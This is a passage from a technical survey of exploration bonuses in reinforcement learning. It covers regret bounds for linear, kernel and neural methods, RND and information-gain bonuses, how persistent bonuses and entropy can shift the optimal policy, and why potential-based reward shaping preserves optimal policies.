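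The bonus also changes, because β gains a term proportional to ζH√(dk), where k is the episode number, to cover error that data cannot remove. The effective number of samples for a feature vector of length 1 is at most k, so this part of the bonus never falls below a constant times ζH√d. This persistent bonus is necessary for the proof because it keeps the values optimistic.

Qian and colleagues face a similar difficulty with states on a continuous line. Their algorithm, C-SCAL+, divides the line into intervals and counts visits to each. States within an interval behave similarly but not identically, so the bonus includes a term that depends on the interval's width and doesn't shrink with more visits. The agent can reduce this term by using narrower intervals for longer runs, but then it has more intervals to explore. If rewards and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to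 the distance between states, regret grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T.

### Kernels and very wide networks

Kernel methods avoid choosing a short list of features. A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two state-action pairs z and z′ are, and therefore how much data on one should influence the estimate for the other. This is equivalent to a feature vector that may have infinitely many entries. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, extend LSVI-UCB to this setting with the bonus

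β · √( [ k(z, z) − k_D(z)ᵀ(K_D + λI)⁻¹k_D(z) ] / λ ),

where K_D contains the similarities between all past observations and k_D(z) those between z and each past observation. The first term inside the brackets is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the part the data has removed. If different pairs have zero similarity and each pair has similarity 1 with itself, the formula again gives β/√(n + λ).

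The earlier regret bound becomes infinite when d is infinite, so Yang and colleagues replace d with the maximum information gain Γ, which measures the most that K observations could reveal about the unknown function. Regret over K episodes is then at most 5βH√(KΓ), assuming that applying Bellman's equation to any bounded value function gives a function in the kernel's function space.

For a very smooth kernel, such as the bell-shaped squared exponential, Γ grows only as a power of ln K. The bound is then of order H²(ln K)^(1+1.5d)·√K, where d is now the number of inputs. This bound is sublinear in K, but with four inputs the logarithmic factor is (ln K)⁷, which is about 100 million after a million episodes. Even ignoring H and the constants, the bound drops below K only after about 10²⁴ episodes.

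Vakili and Olkhovskaya (2023) point out in *Kernelized Reinforcement Learning with Order Optimal Regret Bounds* that, for rougher kernels, the earlier bound can grow faster than the number of episodes and so guarantee nothing. Their algorithm divides the state-action space into ever smaller cells and computes each cell's bonus using only the data within it. For the common Matérn kernels with smoothness ν and d inputs, regret over K episodes grows as K^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), which matches a known lower bound for the simpler bandit problem. With 100 inputs and ν = 2.5, the exponent is 0.976, and halving the average regret would take about four trillion times as many episodes. Because of the lower bound, no algorithm can avoid this slow rate without assuming more than smoothness.

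Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for neural networks with one hidden layer. As features, they use the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. If the layer is wide enough, training barely moves the weights from their random starting values, so the gradients hardly change and the network is almost linear in them. The kernel proof then applies, with an extra error term for the part that isn't linear.

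The required network width grows at least as K¹³H¹⁴, which is 10⁵³ neurons for K = 1,000 episodes of H = 10 steps, before counting further factors. If the width stays fixed while training continues, the extra error eventually dominates the bound. The algorithm also has to find the best possible fit to all past data at every step of every episode, and its matrix Λ has a row and a column for every trained weight. Practical networks are much narrower, and they work well partly because training changes their features, which this proof excludes.

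### Model uncertainty as a bonus

Some recent methods learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that also gives an uncertainty σ for each prediction. Before each episode, the agent finds the policy that maximises task reward plus β·σ, treating the model's average prediction as correct.

Sukhija and colleagues prove that regret in task reward grows sublinearly for many common kernels, even though the agent maximizes a mix of task reward and exploration bonuses. The model's error along a policy's path limits how far the policy's true return can differ from its predicted return. With a large enough β, the bonuses cover that difference, so the mixed objective is at least as high as the true task return for every policy at once. The rest of the proof bounds the agent's loss by the model's uncertainty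 along the agent's path, much as in the tabular proof.

Over N episodes, regret is at most of order Γ^(3/2)·√N, which is sublinear if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/3). The theorem assumes a known reward function, continuous dynamics that fit a known kernel, and a Gaussian-process model, whose σ can be calculated exactly. Versions of the theorem also cover endless problems, with and without discounting.

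The larger-scale experiments replace the Gaussian process with neural networks and tune β automatically instead of using the theorem's value. On a real remote-controlled car with a sparse reward for parking, the agent learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. Without the bonus, the same method succeeded in one of five attempts and learned to stay still in the other four. With images as input, the bonus made little difference on most tasks but helped on a few, including the Atari game Venture, where the agent without it never scored. The approach can therefore work with neural networks, but the regret bound doesn't apply to these experiments.

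### Does information gain fade too fast?

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies a bonus equal to the information gained about the environment. It proves that this bonus goes to zero as the agent's beliefs converge to the truth, even if the environment is noisy, and that a policy's value with bonuses included converges to its value for the task alone.

For Gaussian-process models with a Matérn kernel, the paper gives a rate of n^(−1/(2+D/α)) for how the bonus shrinks with n data points, where D is the number of inputs and α is the smoothness of the dynamics. With α = 2, halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data for two inputs and 128 times as much for ten. The rate applies to data collected passively or at random, but an agent chooses its own data.

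These results require beliefs that converge to the truth, which an agent that has dropped an action may never reach. The size of the bonus is also a concern. For a single quantity measured with Gaussian noise of variance s², the information gain from one more measurement is

½ · ln(1 + σ²/s²),

which is about σ²/(2s²) once σ is small. If σ shrinks as 1/√n, the information gain shrinks as 1/n, the rate that Kolter and Ng proved too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. The bonus in SOMBRL is proportional to σ itself and avoids this problem.

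The paper's practical method estimates the expected information gain from the disagreement between several networks. In a test where one region was much noisier than the rest, the estimate stayed low there once the networks had enough data, while a bonus based on total unpredictability stayed high. Agents with the information-gain bonus also did well in tasks with sparse rewards. However, the convergence theorem applies to exact Bayesian beliefs, which the networks only approximate.

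Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, add a similar bonus to standard algorithms that learn action values directly. They prove sublinear regret only for bandits, and only for a variant that takes the most informative action with some probability and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated reward. Because this variant never combines the two criteria, the bonus doesn't have to outweigh a difference in reward, and how fast it shrinks doesn't matter.

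Sukhija and colleagues' main algorithm combines task reward, information gain and a bonus for acting unpredictably. They prove that its updates converge to the best policy for this combined objective, which may not be the best one for the task. They leave a regret bound for problems with more than one state to future work. In their experiments, the algorithm matched or beat the alternatives on almost every control task.

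### What random network distillation measures

RND rewards a network's error in imitating a fixed random network, and it was long unclear what kind of uncertainty this error represents. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) answered this in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* for infinitely wide networks trained until they stop changing. In that limit, the average squared error is proportional to the variance between the predictions of independently initialised networks trained on the same data. If the RND network has M outputs, half its mean squared error has the same distribution as the variance measured from M + 1 separate networks.

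That variance is not quite Bayesian uncertainty, because the network's random starting values and its training process generally follow different kernels. Zanger and colleagues construct a target network that makes the two kernels match. The error then behaves like a random draw from the exact Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network, centred on zero.

The paper tests its results on small networks with 10 training points and three inputs, and the discrepancy shrank as the networks became wider. It is still an open question what happens in narrower networks that learn their own features. The paper contains no regret bound and no experiment with an exploring agent.

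Even in the ideal limit, there are two obstacles to using this result in an optimism proof. First, RND's bonus is the squared error, which corresponds to a variance, while the bonuses in the linear and kernel proofs are proportional to a standard deviation. Second, a fully trained predictor matches its noiseless target exactly on every observation it has seen, so the bonus would fall to zero after a single visit. One visit is enough to learn a deterministic outcome, but estimating the average of a random outcome takes more. In practice, the predictor learns gradually, so the bonus doesn't drop to zero at once, but how fast it shrinks depends on the training settings, not on how random the task is.

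### Two conditions for a learned bonus

The tabular argument carries over if a learned bonus meets two conditions. One is that, with high probability, the weighted bonus is at least as large as the agent's estimation error:

| estimated value − ( reward + expected value of the next state ) | ≤ β·b(s, a).

This must hold for every state-action pair the optimal policy might use, including those the agent has never tried, because otherwise the agent could underrate the best action and abandon it. SOMBRL similarly requires a well-calibrated model, meaning that the true dynamics lie within a known multiple of σ of the prediction. Sukhija and colleagues note that their guarantees could extend to well-calibrated neural networks. Disagreement between networks doesn't ensure calibration, since they can all make the same mistake.

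The other condition is that the sum of the bonuses over the agent's actual visits grows more slowly than the number of visits. In the linear case, each visit multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + b², where b is the bonus before weighting. If λ = 1 and no feature vector is longer than 1, the determinant after K visits is at most (1 + K/d)^d. It follows that the squared bonuses add up to at most 2d·ln(1 + K/d), and the bonuses themselves to at most

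√( 2dK · ln(1 + K/d) ).

For 10 features and a million visits, this is about 15,000, or an average of 0.015 per visit. A prediction-error bonus does not meet this condition when the agent is in front of a noisy TV.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone, with a huge constant bonus or with none at all. A designer can check the sum by adding up the bonuses during training, but checking whether they cover the estimation error requires the true values, which the agent is still trying to learn. If the network generalises too well, the total would look acceptable even if the agent had never tried the best action.

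## When does a lasting bonus change the best policy?

A noisy TV can sustain a prediction-error bonus for as long as the agent trains. Even after learning everything it can about its environment, the agent may still watch the TV instead of doing the task, because the mixed objective rewards watching. If the learning algorithm finds the policy that maximises the mixed objective, any task reward the agent still loses is due to the bonus itself.

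### How much task value a bonus can cost

Suppose the bonus at every step lies between 0 and some maximum B. Let π* be a task-optimal policy, π† the best policy for the mixed objective, and J_bonus(π) the discounted sum of the unweighted bonuses that a policy π collects. No policy beats π† on the mixed objective, so

J_task(π†) + β·J_bonus(π†) ≥ J_task(π*) + β·J_bonus(π*).

Rearranging this gives a limit on the task value the agent loses:

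J_task(π*) − J_task(π†) ≤ β·[ J_bonus(π†) − J_bonus(π*) ].

J_bonus is never below 0, and it is never above B + γB + γ²B + …, which adds up to B/(1 − γ). The difference in brackets is therefore at most B/(1 − γ), and

J_task(π*) − J_task(π†) ≤ βB/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a weighted bonus of at most 0.01 per step can cost the agent up to 1 in task value.

To apply the last inequality, we need to know only the range of the bonus, but the one before it is often more informative because it shows that the loss depends on how much more bonus π† collects than π*. Even a large bonus causes no loss if the task-optimal policy π* collects as much of it as π† does.

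*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the mixed objective as a way to solve a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises task reward subject to collecting a minimum total bonus. π† earns at least as much task reward as any other policy that collects at least as much bonus. A lasting bonus therefore acts like a permanent exploration quota, which the agent must meet even when there is nothing useful left to find.

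### When the best policy stays the same

A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. Let Δ be the difference in task value between the best of them and the next best, ignoring ties. If the bonus depends only on the state and action, some deterministic policy maximises the mixed objective. When βB/(1 − γ) is smaller than Δ, that policy loses less than Δ in task value, so it must be task-optimal even though the bonus never fades.

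But Δ can be tiny. Suppose the agent has a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching some state, and the wrong action there lowers the return by 0.5. A policy that makes only this mistake loses at most 0.0005 in expected return, so Δ is no larger than that.

Comparing actions within each state avoids this problem. The bonus raises an action's optimal value by between 0 and βB/(1 − γ). The action gap in a state is the difference in task value between its best action and the next best. If this gap is larger than βB/(1 − γ), the best action stays the best, however rarely the agent visits the state.

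Both tests are conservative. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a bonus for entering square 2 changes the best policy from square 3 at 0.19. The test based on whole policies guarantees safety only below 0.1, because the next-best deterministic policy from square 3 never reaches the goal and loses 1. The action gap in square 3 is 0.19, so the test based on actions guarantees safety only below 0.019. It is more conservative here because it combines the smallest loss with the largest total bonus, which no single policy produces in this corridor. An agent that steps up once and then goes straight to the goal loses only 0.19 but collects the bonus once, and an agent that collects the bonus forever never reaches the goal.

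Long horizons make the action gap less useful. If the agent can undo a wrong move in one step, the mistake only delays the reward by two steps, so the gap is 1 − γ² times the reward. In square 3, the gap falls from 0.19 at γ = 0.9 to 0.02 at γ = 0.99, while the largest possible sum of bonuses grows tenfold, so the largest weighted bonus that passes the test falls from 0.019 to 0.0002.

### A noisy screen

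Suppose an agent starts in front of a noisy screen, ten moves from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value of that reward is 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. The screen gives a weighted bonus of c for every step the agent spends watching, and the rest of the room gives none. Watching forever has a discounted value of c/(1 − γ) = 100c, so it gives a higher return than going to the goal if c is above about 0.0091.

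The agent either leaves immediately or watches forever, because after a step of watching it faces the same choice as before. If one step was worthwhile, the next one is too. A bonus of 0.0090 has no effect on the best policy, but a bonus of 0.0092 reduces its task value from 0.914 to zero. The loss just above the threshold is almost exactly βB/(1 − γ), so the general bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

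For any discount factor the threshold is γ⁹(1 − γ):

| γ | Value of the goal | Weighted bonus per step above which the agent stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.0010 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.039 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.032 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.0010 |

The threshold is highest at γ = 0.9. With a lower γ, the agent gives little weight to a goal ten steps away, so a small immediate bonus is enough to keep it from going there. With a higher γ, the goal is worth slightly more, but an endless stream of bonuses is worth far more. Designers often raise γ to give distant rewards more weight, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the bonus needed to distract this agent to about a ninth.

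The agent can leave before a fading bonus reaches zero. If the screen's weighted bonus were 0.05/√n on the nth step of watching, it would drop below the threshold after about 30 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 2,500 at γ = 0.999.

The result changes if the episode ends after 100 steps and the agent can see a clock. If c is between 0.0091 and about 0.096, the best policy is to watch for 90 steps and then walk to the goal just in time. The agent still succeeds in every episode, but the discounted task value falls from 0.91 to 0.37. A designer who measured only the success rate would not notice that the bonus had changed the best policy.

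*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* uses a similar calculation to design a distracting reward. In its MysteryPath task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid, and a wrong step sends it back to the start. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. In one version, the researchers added a reward of about 0.0008 for re-entering a known tile. With γ = 0.995, collecting this reward forever is worth at most 0.156. Reaching the goal is worth 0.53 even on the last of the 128 steps, so abandoning the goal to revisit tiles cannot be the best policy.

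But the calculation only identifies the best policy, not whether the agent will find it, and the distraction still greatly impaired learning. Without an exploration bonus, agents with five kinds of memory network had succeeded in 14–20% of test episodes, and with the distraction they succeeded in only 2–7%.

### Harmless and harmful bonuses

The inequality with the brackets separates harmless bonuses from harmful ones. The simplest harmless bonus is a constant c at every step of a task that never ends. It adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so no value of c changes how the policies rank. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, rely on this when they limit their search to rewards between −1 and 1 in a task without episodes.

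The same constant bonus can change the best policy if the agent can end the task. Suppose every step gives a bonus of c, wherever the agent is in the room with the screen. Walking to the goal earns 0.914 plus ten steps of bonus, and staying away earns 100c. The agent prefers to stay away if c is above (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.0101. The distance to the goal doesn't affect this threshold, because the agent also collects the bonus on the way there. On the last step, it chooses between a reward of 1 and all future bonuses.

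A negative constant has the opposite effect. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, an agent in square 1 can leave at once through the worthless top exit or take three moves to the goal. A penalty of p per move makes the top exit better if p is above 0.47. Designers can avoid both effects by letting the bonus continue after the episode ends, as RND does, so that every policy collects the constant forever.

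Potential-based shaping is also harmless, because the extra rewards along a path cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting state.

A bonus that varies from step to step is harmless at any weight if the task-optimal policy also collects the most bonus, because the difference in brackets is then zero or negative and the loss is zero. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* contains a proof for one such case, in which the agent has to repeat a dictated sequence of symbols in reverse order. The episode ends at the first mistake, so the longer of two attempts at the same sequence collects every bonus the shorter one did, and perhaps more.

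The proof's condition on γ concerns the task reward. If the agent receives the reward for all its correct symbols at the end, each further correct symbol delays that reward by one step, so an agent with a low γ might prefer to make a deliberate mistake and get the reward sooner. For the ten-symbol lists in the experiments, the proof requires γ above 0.9, and the researchers used 0.99. Neither of the two bonuses they tested changed the success rate of any network by more than 8 percentage points. The NovelD result is weak evidence, because NovelD rewards only new observations and the display looks the same throughout the reproduction phase, so the bonus there was zero. The other bonus, E3B, averaged about 0.015 per step after weighting.

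The noisy screen is the opposite case, where the agent can earn the bonus only by neglecting the task. Chen and colleagues illustrate a similar situation with a map that has task rewards along the top and novelty spread evenly over all locations. An agent can raise its total reward by walking along a corridor at the bottom that contains no task reward.

Many bonuses partly align with the task and partly compete with it. E3B measures how different an observation is from earlier ones in the same episode. The comparison restarts each episode, so the bonus never fades over training. In MysteryPath, it averaged 0.021 per step after weighting. Over a full episode of 128 steps, with γ = 0.995, the discounted total is about 2, twice the reward for success. The general bound therefore does not guarantee that success remains worth pursuing. But E3B raised the success rate from 17% to 63% for the network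 that gained most. The agent has to try new tiles to find the path, so much of the bonus comes from doing the task.

The same bonus reduced success when the researchers changed the task reward to 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. Success averaged over the five memory networks was 49% without E3B and 39% with it. The task reward already rewarded useful steps, and the bonus still rewarded novelty. With the original task reward, raising E3B's weight from 0.03 to 0.1 also reduced success after 5 million steps from over 20% to zero in two networks, although the researchers ran each network only once at the higher weight. These drops could come from a changed optimum or from slower learning, and success rates alone don't show which.

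### The entropy bonus

The entropy bonus, a lasting bonus with unusually simple mathematics, rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. When the agent takes action a in state s, the bonus is −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability its policy gave to that action. The average bonus in a state is the policy's entropy there, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and log|A| if it chooses uniformly among |A| actions. Researchers usually write τ for the bonus's weight and call it the temperature.

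The earlier derivation applies with B = log|A|, so the best policy for the mixed objective loses at most

τ · log|A| / (1 − γ)

in task value. With four actions, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1.39.

For a single choice between actions with values Q(a), the policy that maximises average value plus τ times entropy is

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ over a′ of exp(Q(a′)/τ).

With an entropy bonus, the best policy for the mixed objective gives every action a positive probability, so it is never exactly task-optimal, however small τ is, unless all the actions are equally good. The tests based on gaps don't contradict this, because they compare deterministic policies, and the entropy bonus can always favour a slightly random policy that loses less than any deterministic mistake would.

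Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of 1 and 0.9, with γ = 0.99. At τ = 0.1, it takes the worse action 27% of the time and loses a discounted total of 2.7 out of 100, while the bound is 6.9. At τ = 0.01, it takes the worse action once in about 22,000 choices and loses a total of 0.0005, while the bound is 0.69. The bound falls in proportion to τ, but the actual loss falls much faster once τ is well below the action gap.

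After training, a designer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable action. This action is the task-optimal one in any state where the action gap is larger than the bound.

This doesn't work if the entropy bonus has changed which behavior scores highest. Suppose the goal ten steps away is again worth 0.914 and ends the episode. An agent with four actions and τ = 0.01 that wanders at random forever, without reaching the goal, collects 1.39 in bonuses. Walking to the goal earns at most 1.05, even with the full entropy bonus at every step. The best policy for the mixed objective therefore avoids the goal, and its most probable actions do not lead there.

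The bound also requires a finite number of actions. If the agent draws its action from a normal distribution, as many robot controllers do, the entropy grows without limit as the distribution widens.

### A slightly wrong objective that is easier to optimise

So far we have assumed that the learning algorithm always finds the best policy for its objective. Policy-gradient methods, which many agents with exploration bonuses use, don't always do so. They repeatedly estimate which small change to the policy's parameters would raise the objective, then make that change. They can therefore stop at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the objective even though a better policy exists further away. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) studies when a bonus can help with this problem without moving the optimum far.

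They use two criteria. An objective is ε-coherent if the policy that maximises it loses at most ε in task reward compared with the optimum. This loss is at most βB/(1 − γ). An objective is pseudoconcave, in their simplified definition, if it has a single maximum and its slope is zero nowhere else. Gradient ascent can then find the maximum from any starting point, provided the steps meet suitable conditions. If an objective meets both criteria, the policy it finds is within ε of optimal.

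In their main example, a car starts at rest in the shallower of two valleys and has to cross the hill between them. Its reward increases with depth. The policy has only two parameters, which set how strongly the car steers towards the deeper valley and how random its actions are, so the researchers could map the whole objective. Without a bonus, the objective has a global maximum with a task return of 71.8 and a local maximum with a return of 62.2.

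They then added either the entropy bonus on actions or a bonus that rewards the car for being in positions its policy rarely visits. A policy collects the most of the second bonus by spreading its time evenly over all positions. The table shows the task return at each maximum of the resulting objective.

| Bonus | Weight | Best policy for the objective | Other local maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.8 | 62.2 |
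| Positions | 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Positions | 0.1 | 71.7 | none |
| Positions | 1 | 68.6 | none |
| Actions | 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Actions | 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Actions | 0.5 | 64.1 | none |

At a weight of 0.1, the bonus on positions removed the local maximum and lowered the best policy's task return by only 0.1. The bonus on actions removed it only at a weight that lowered that return by 7.7, so gradient ascent would reliably lead to a policy not much better than the old local maximum. The two bonuses' weights aren't on the same scale, but both bonuses make the objective easier to optimize by making it less faithful to the task. Bolland and colleagues suggest that harder problems may need weights that change during training.

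The bonus on positions depends on how often the current policy visits each one. The researchers estimated these frequencies by simulation for every setting of the two parameters, but they say this method would not scale to complex problems.

A bonus can help even if the task objective has no local maximum. In another of their examples, an agent walks along 15 tiles to a target with a reward of 100. The policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of going right, and the return rises steadily up to θ = 1. But the algorithm collects only eight runs of 100 steps before each update. If θ is small, probably none of them will reach the target. All the rewards are then zero, so the estimated slope is zero too, as it would be at a maximum.

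Both bonuses made an update in the right direction more likely. Bolland and colleagues report that the best θ stayed at 1 with either bonus. For the bonus on actions, this can only be approximately true, because at θ = 1 adding a small enough amount of randomness raises the entropy bonus more than it lowers the reward. The shift in the best θ may be too small to see.

They also consider where the bonus leads the agent. Because the agent usually receives a bonus at every step, gradient ascent can increase it easily and may at first move mostly towards the policy with the highest bonus. This is harmless if updates near that policy also tend to improve the task return. In the corridor of tiles, the entropy bonus on actions is highest at θ = 0.5, where the agent reaches the target more often than with a small θ.

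The same effect appears in neural networks on a version of MysteryPath that subtracts 1/128 for each step off the path. The penalty doesn't change the best achievable return, because an agent that knows the path never steps off it. Without a bonus, all the networks converged to policies that stayed on safe tiles until time ran out, with a success rate of zero. In the runs where the researchers tracked when the first success occurred, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while those with a bonus reached it within the first 10,000. E3B and NovelD both raised the success rate of the two best networks to between 55% and 59%. NovelD's bonus per step was only about 0.3 times the penalty, so it did not work simply by outweighing the penalty.

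### When the wrong reward is better for a limited agent

All the arguments about the bound assume that an agent pursuing the task reward would find the task-optimal policy. But an agent that can't plan far ahead may earn more task reward by pursuing a different objective.

Suppose an agent in square 2 of the corridor considers only its next reward, and chooses at random when two moves look equally good. Neither move from square 2 gives a reward, so the agent wanders, reaching the goal two times out of three and leaving through the top exit the rest of the time. With a bonus of 0.3 for entering square 3, it steps down, sees a reward of 1 on the next move, and always reaches the goal, which is optimal for the task. But the same bonus would stop an agent that plans ahead with γ = 0.9 from ever finishing, because moving back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever is worth more to it than reaching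 the goal.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) generalize this idea. They define the optimal reward function for a particular agent as the one with which it achieves the highest average fitness across a range of environments. Fitness is their term for the measure of success. If the candidate reward functions include one based directly on fitness, the best candidate does at least as well as that one and may do better.

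Singh and colleagues tested this with an agent that needs food and water. The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with walls, and the food and water are in different corners, which vary from one environment to the next. Its fitness rises by one each time it eats. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at every step. The agent learns by Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

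Many of these reward functions led to higher fitness than the best one based only on eating, and all that did so penalised thirst. The best overall gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. The size of the penalty was critical, because some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent rarely ate.

The worst of the eating-based rewards that Singh and colleagues single out gave a positive reward for eating and exactly zero otherwise. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from this reward would not change the best policy, but it would change how the agent learns, because the agent's estimates all start close to zero. If each hungry step gives −0.05 and γ = 0.99, going hungry forever is worth −5, so an untried action with an estimate near zero looks attractive. Singh and colleagues suggest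 that the original reward did poorly because it lacked this optimism about untried actions.

The experiment shows that a different reward can work better than the true measure of success when an agent has a limited lifetime in which to learn. It doesn't show that the agent would end up with a better policy. Singh and colleagues note that this form of Q-learning converges to the optimal policy for whatever reward it receives. With unlimited time, the thirst penalty would therefore help only by correcting for the agent's discounting, which the fitness measure doesn't use.

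The thirst penalty is also quite unlike a general novelty bonus. It encodes a fact about these environments, that drinking makes eating possible, and the researchers found its size by measuring fitness directly. Running each of the 3,240 reward functions for one lifetime takes 243 million steps, far more experience than any single agent had. A designer who adds a standard bonus to a new task has not done this kind of search.

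A bonus that suits one limited agent may also be wrong for another. In MysteryPath, E3B helped agents that could remember where the path was, but it lowered the success rate of an agent without memory from 6% to 0.2%, because the bonus kept sending the agent to new tiles and the agent could not remember what it found there.

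## Why does potential-based shaping leave the best policy unchanged?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because part of each circle led towards the goal and earned the reward again. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

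An obvious repair is to charge the bicycle agent for riding away as much as it earns for riding towards the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

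Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal for the task alone. This holds for any bounded potential, even a large or poorly chosen one, and the designer doesn't need to know how the environment works.

### A loop with no profit

Suppose there are two states, A and B, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 and γ = 0.9. Going from A to B gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and going back gives 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. The second reward comes one step later, so the agent discounts it, and the discounted total for the round trip is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Staying in B gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 per step.

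The table compares this with a plain bonus of 5 for each entry into B, for an agent that starts in A.

| Behaviour | Shaping rewards | Discounted total | Total from the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B and stay there | 4.5, −0.5, −0.5, … | 0 | 5 |
| Go back and forth forever | 4.5, −5, 4.5, −5, … | 0 | 26.3 |

The plain bonus rewards the agent for going back and forth, while the shaping rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does. If it starts in B instead, that total is −5.

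Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual steps of a loop can still give a positive reward. However, the agent can't raise its total by repeating the loop.

F must use the same discount factor as the agent. If the shaping reward were just Φ(s′) − Φ(s), going to B would add 5 and returning one step later would subtract 5. Because the later loss is discounted, each round trip would leave a net gain of 0.5, and repeating the loop forever would give a discounted total of about 2.6.

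### The proof

Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states the agent passes through. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so do γ²Φ(s₂) and all the later terms. After T steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks to zero, so the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

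The same calculation applies from any state s and after any first action a. Writing Q′ for the Q-function with shaping, this gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best and the gaps between action values don't change. A policy that falls short of the optimum by 0.1 without shaping also falls short by 0.1 with it. Because shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, the previous section's limit on lost task value is zero.

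Ng and colleagues subtract Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation for Q* and regroup the terms. This gives Bellman's equation for the shaped problem, with Q* − Φ as its solution.

An ordinary novelty bonus adds to the agent's total return, so a policy can gain by collecting more of the bonus. A potential difference only moves reward between time steps. The agent gains reward when it enters a promising state and loses it again when it leaves. An agent that could already compute the optimal policy would have no reason to act differently with shaping, so a potential can only influence an agent whose value estimates are still wrong.

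### Other bonuses are unsafe somewhere

The theorem also has a converse. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other transformation of the reward may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". The exception is multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, which doesn't change how policies rank.

The plain bonus for entering B can change the best policy, depending on the size of the task reward. Suppose the agent can also earn a task reward of 2 per step by staying in A, for a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Going back and forth earns no task reward but 26.3 in bonuses, so it becomes the best policy. If staying in A earned 3 per step, the total would be 30, and staying would remain the best policy despite the bonus.

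Any bonus that isn't potential-based can change the best policy in some task. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that if a bonus gives the same discounted total to all endless paths from the same state, it must be the shaping reward of some bounded potential. Any other bonus therefore gives one path a higher discounted total than another from some starting state. Suppose the agent can choose between these two paths, and the task reward favours the second by slightly less than the bonus favours the first. The second path is then better for the task, but adding the bonus makes the first path optimal.

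The original converse assumes the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any state might lead directly to any other. Designers usually know more. In a grid world, for example, they know the agent can't jump between distant squares. Jenner and colleagues show that potential-based shaping is still the only additive reward that is safe for every task and every environment consistent with such knowledge. Their result requires only that whenever a state could lead to two different next states, different actions could lead to them.

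But a designer often has one particular task in mind, and the converse does not rule out other bonuses that are safe for that task. The previous section's bonus for reproducing a dictated sequence isn't potential-based, yet it left the optimal policies unchanged at any weight. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies. The designer has to know something about the task to use these other bonuses safely, but not to use potential-based shaping.

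### The last state of an episode

If an episode ends after T steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains in the return, because no later step subtracts the potential added when the agent entered the last state. The agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, so this term can change the best policy.

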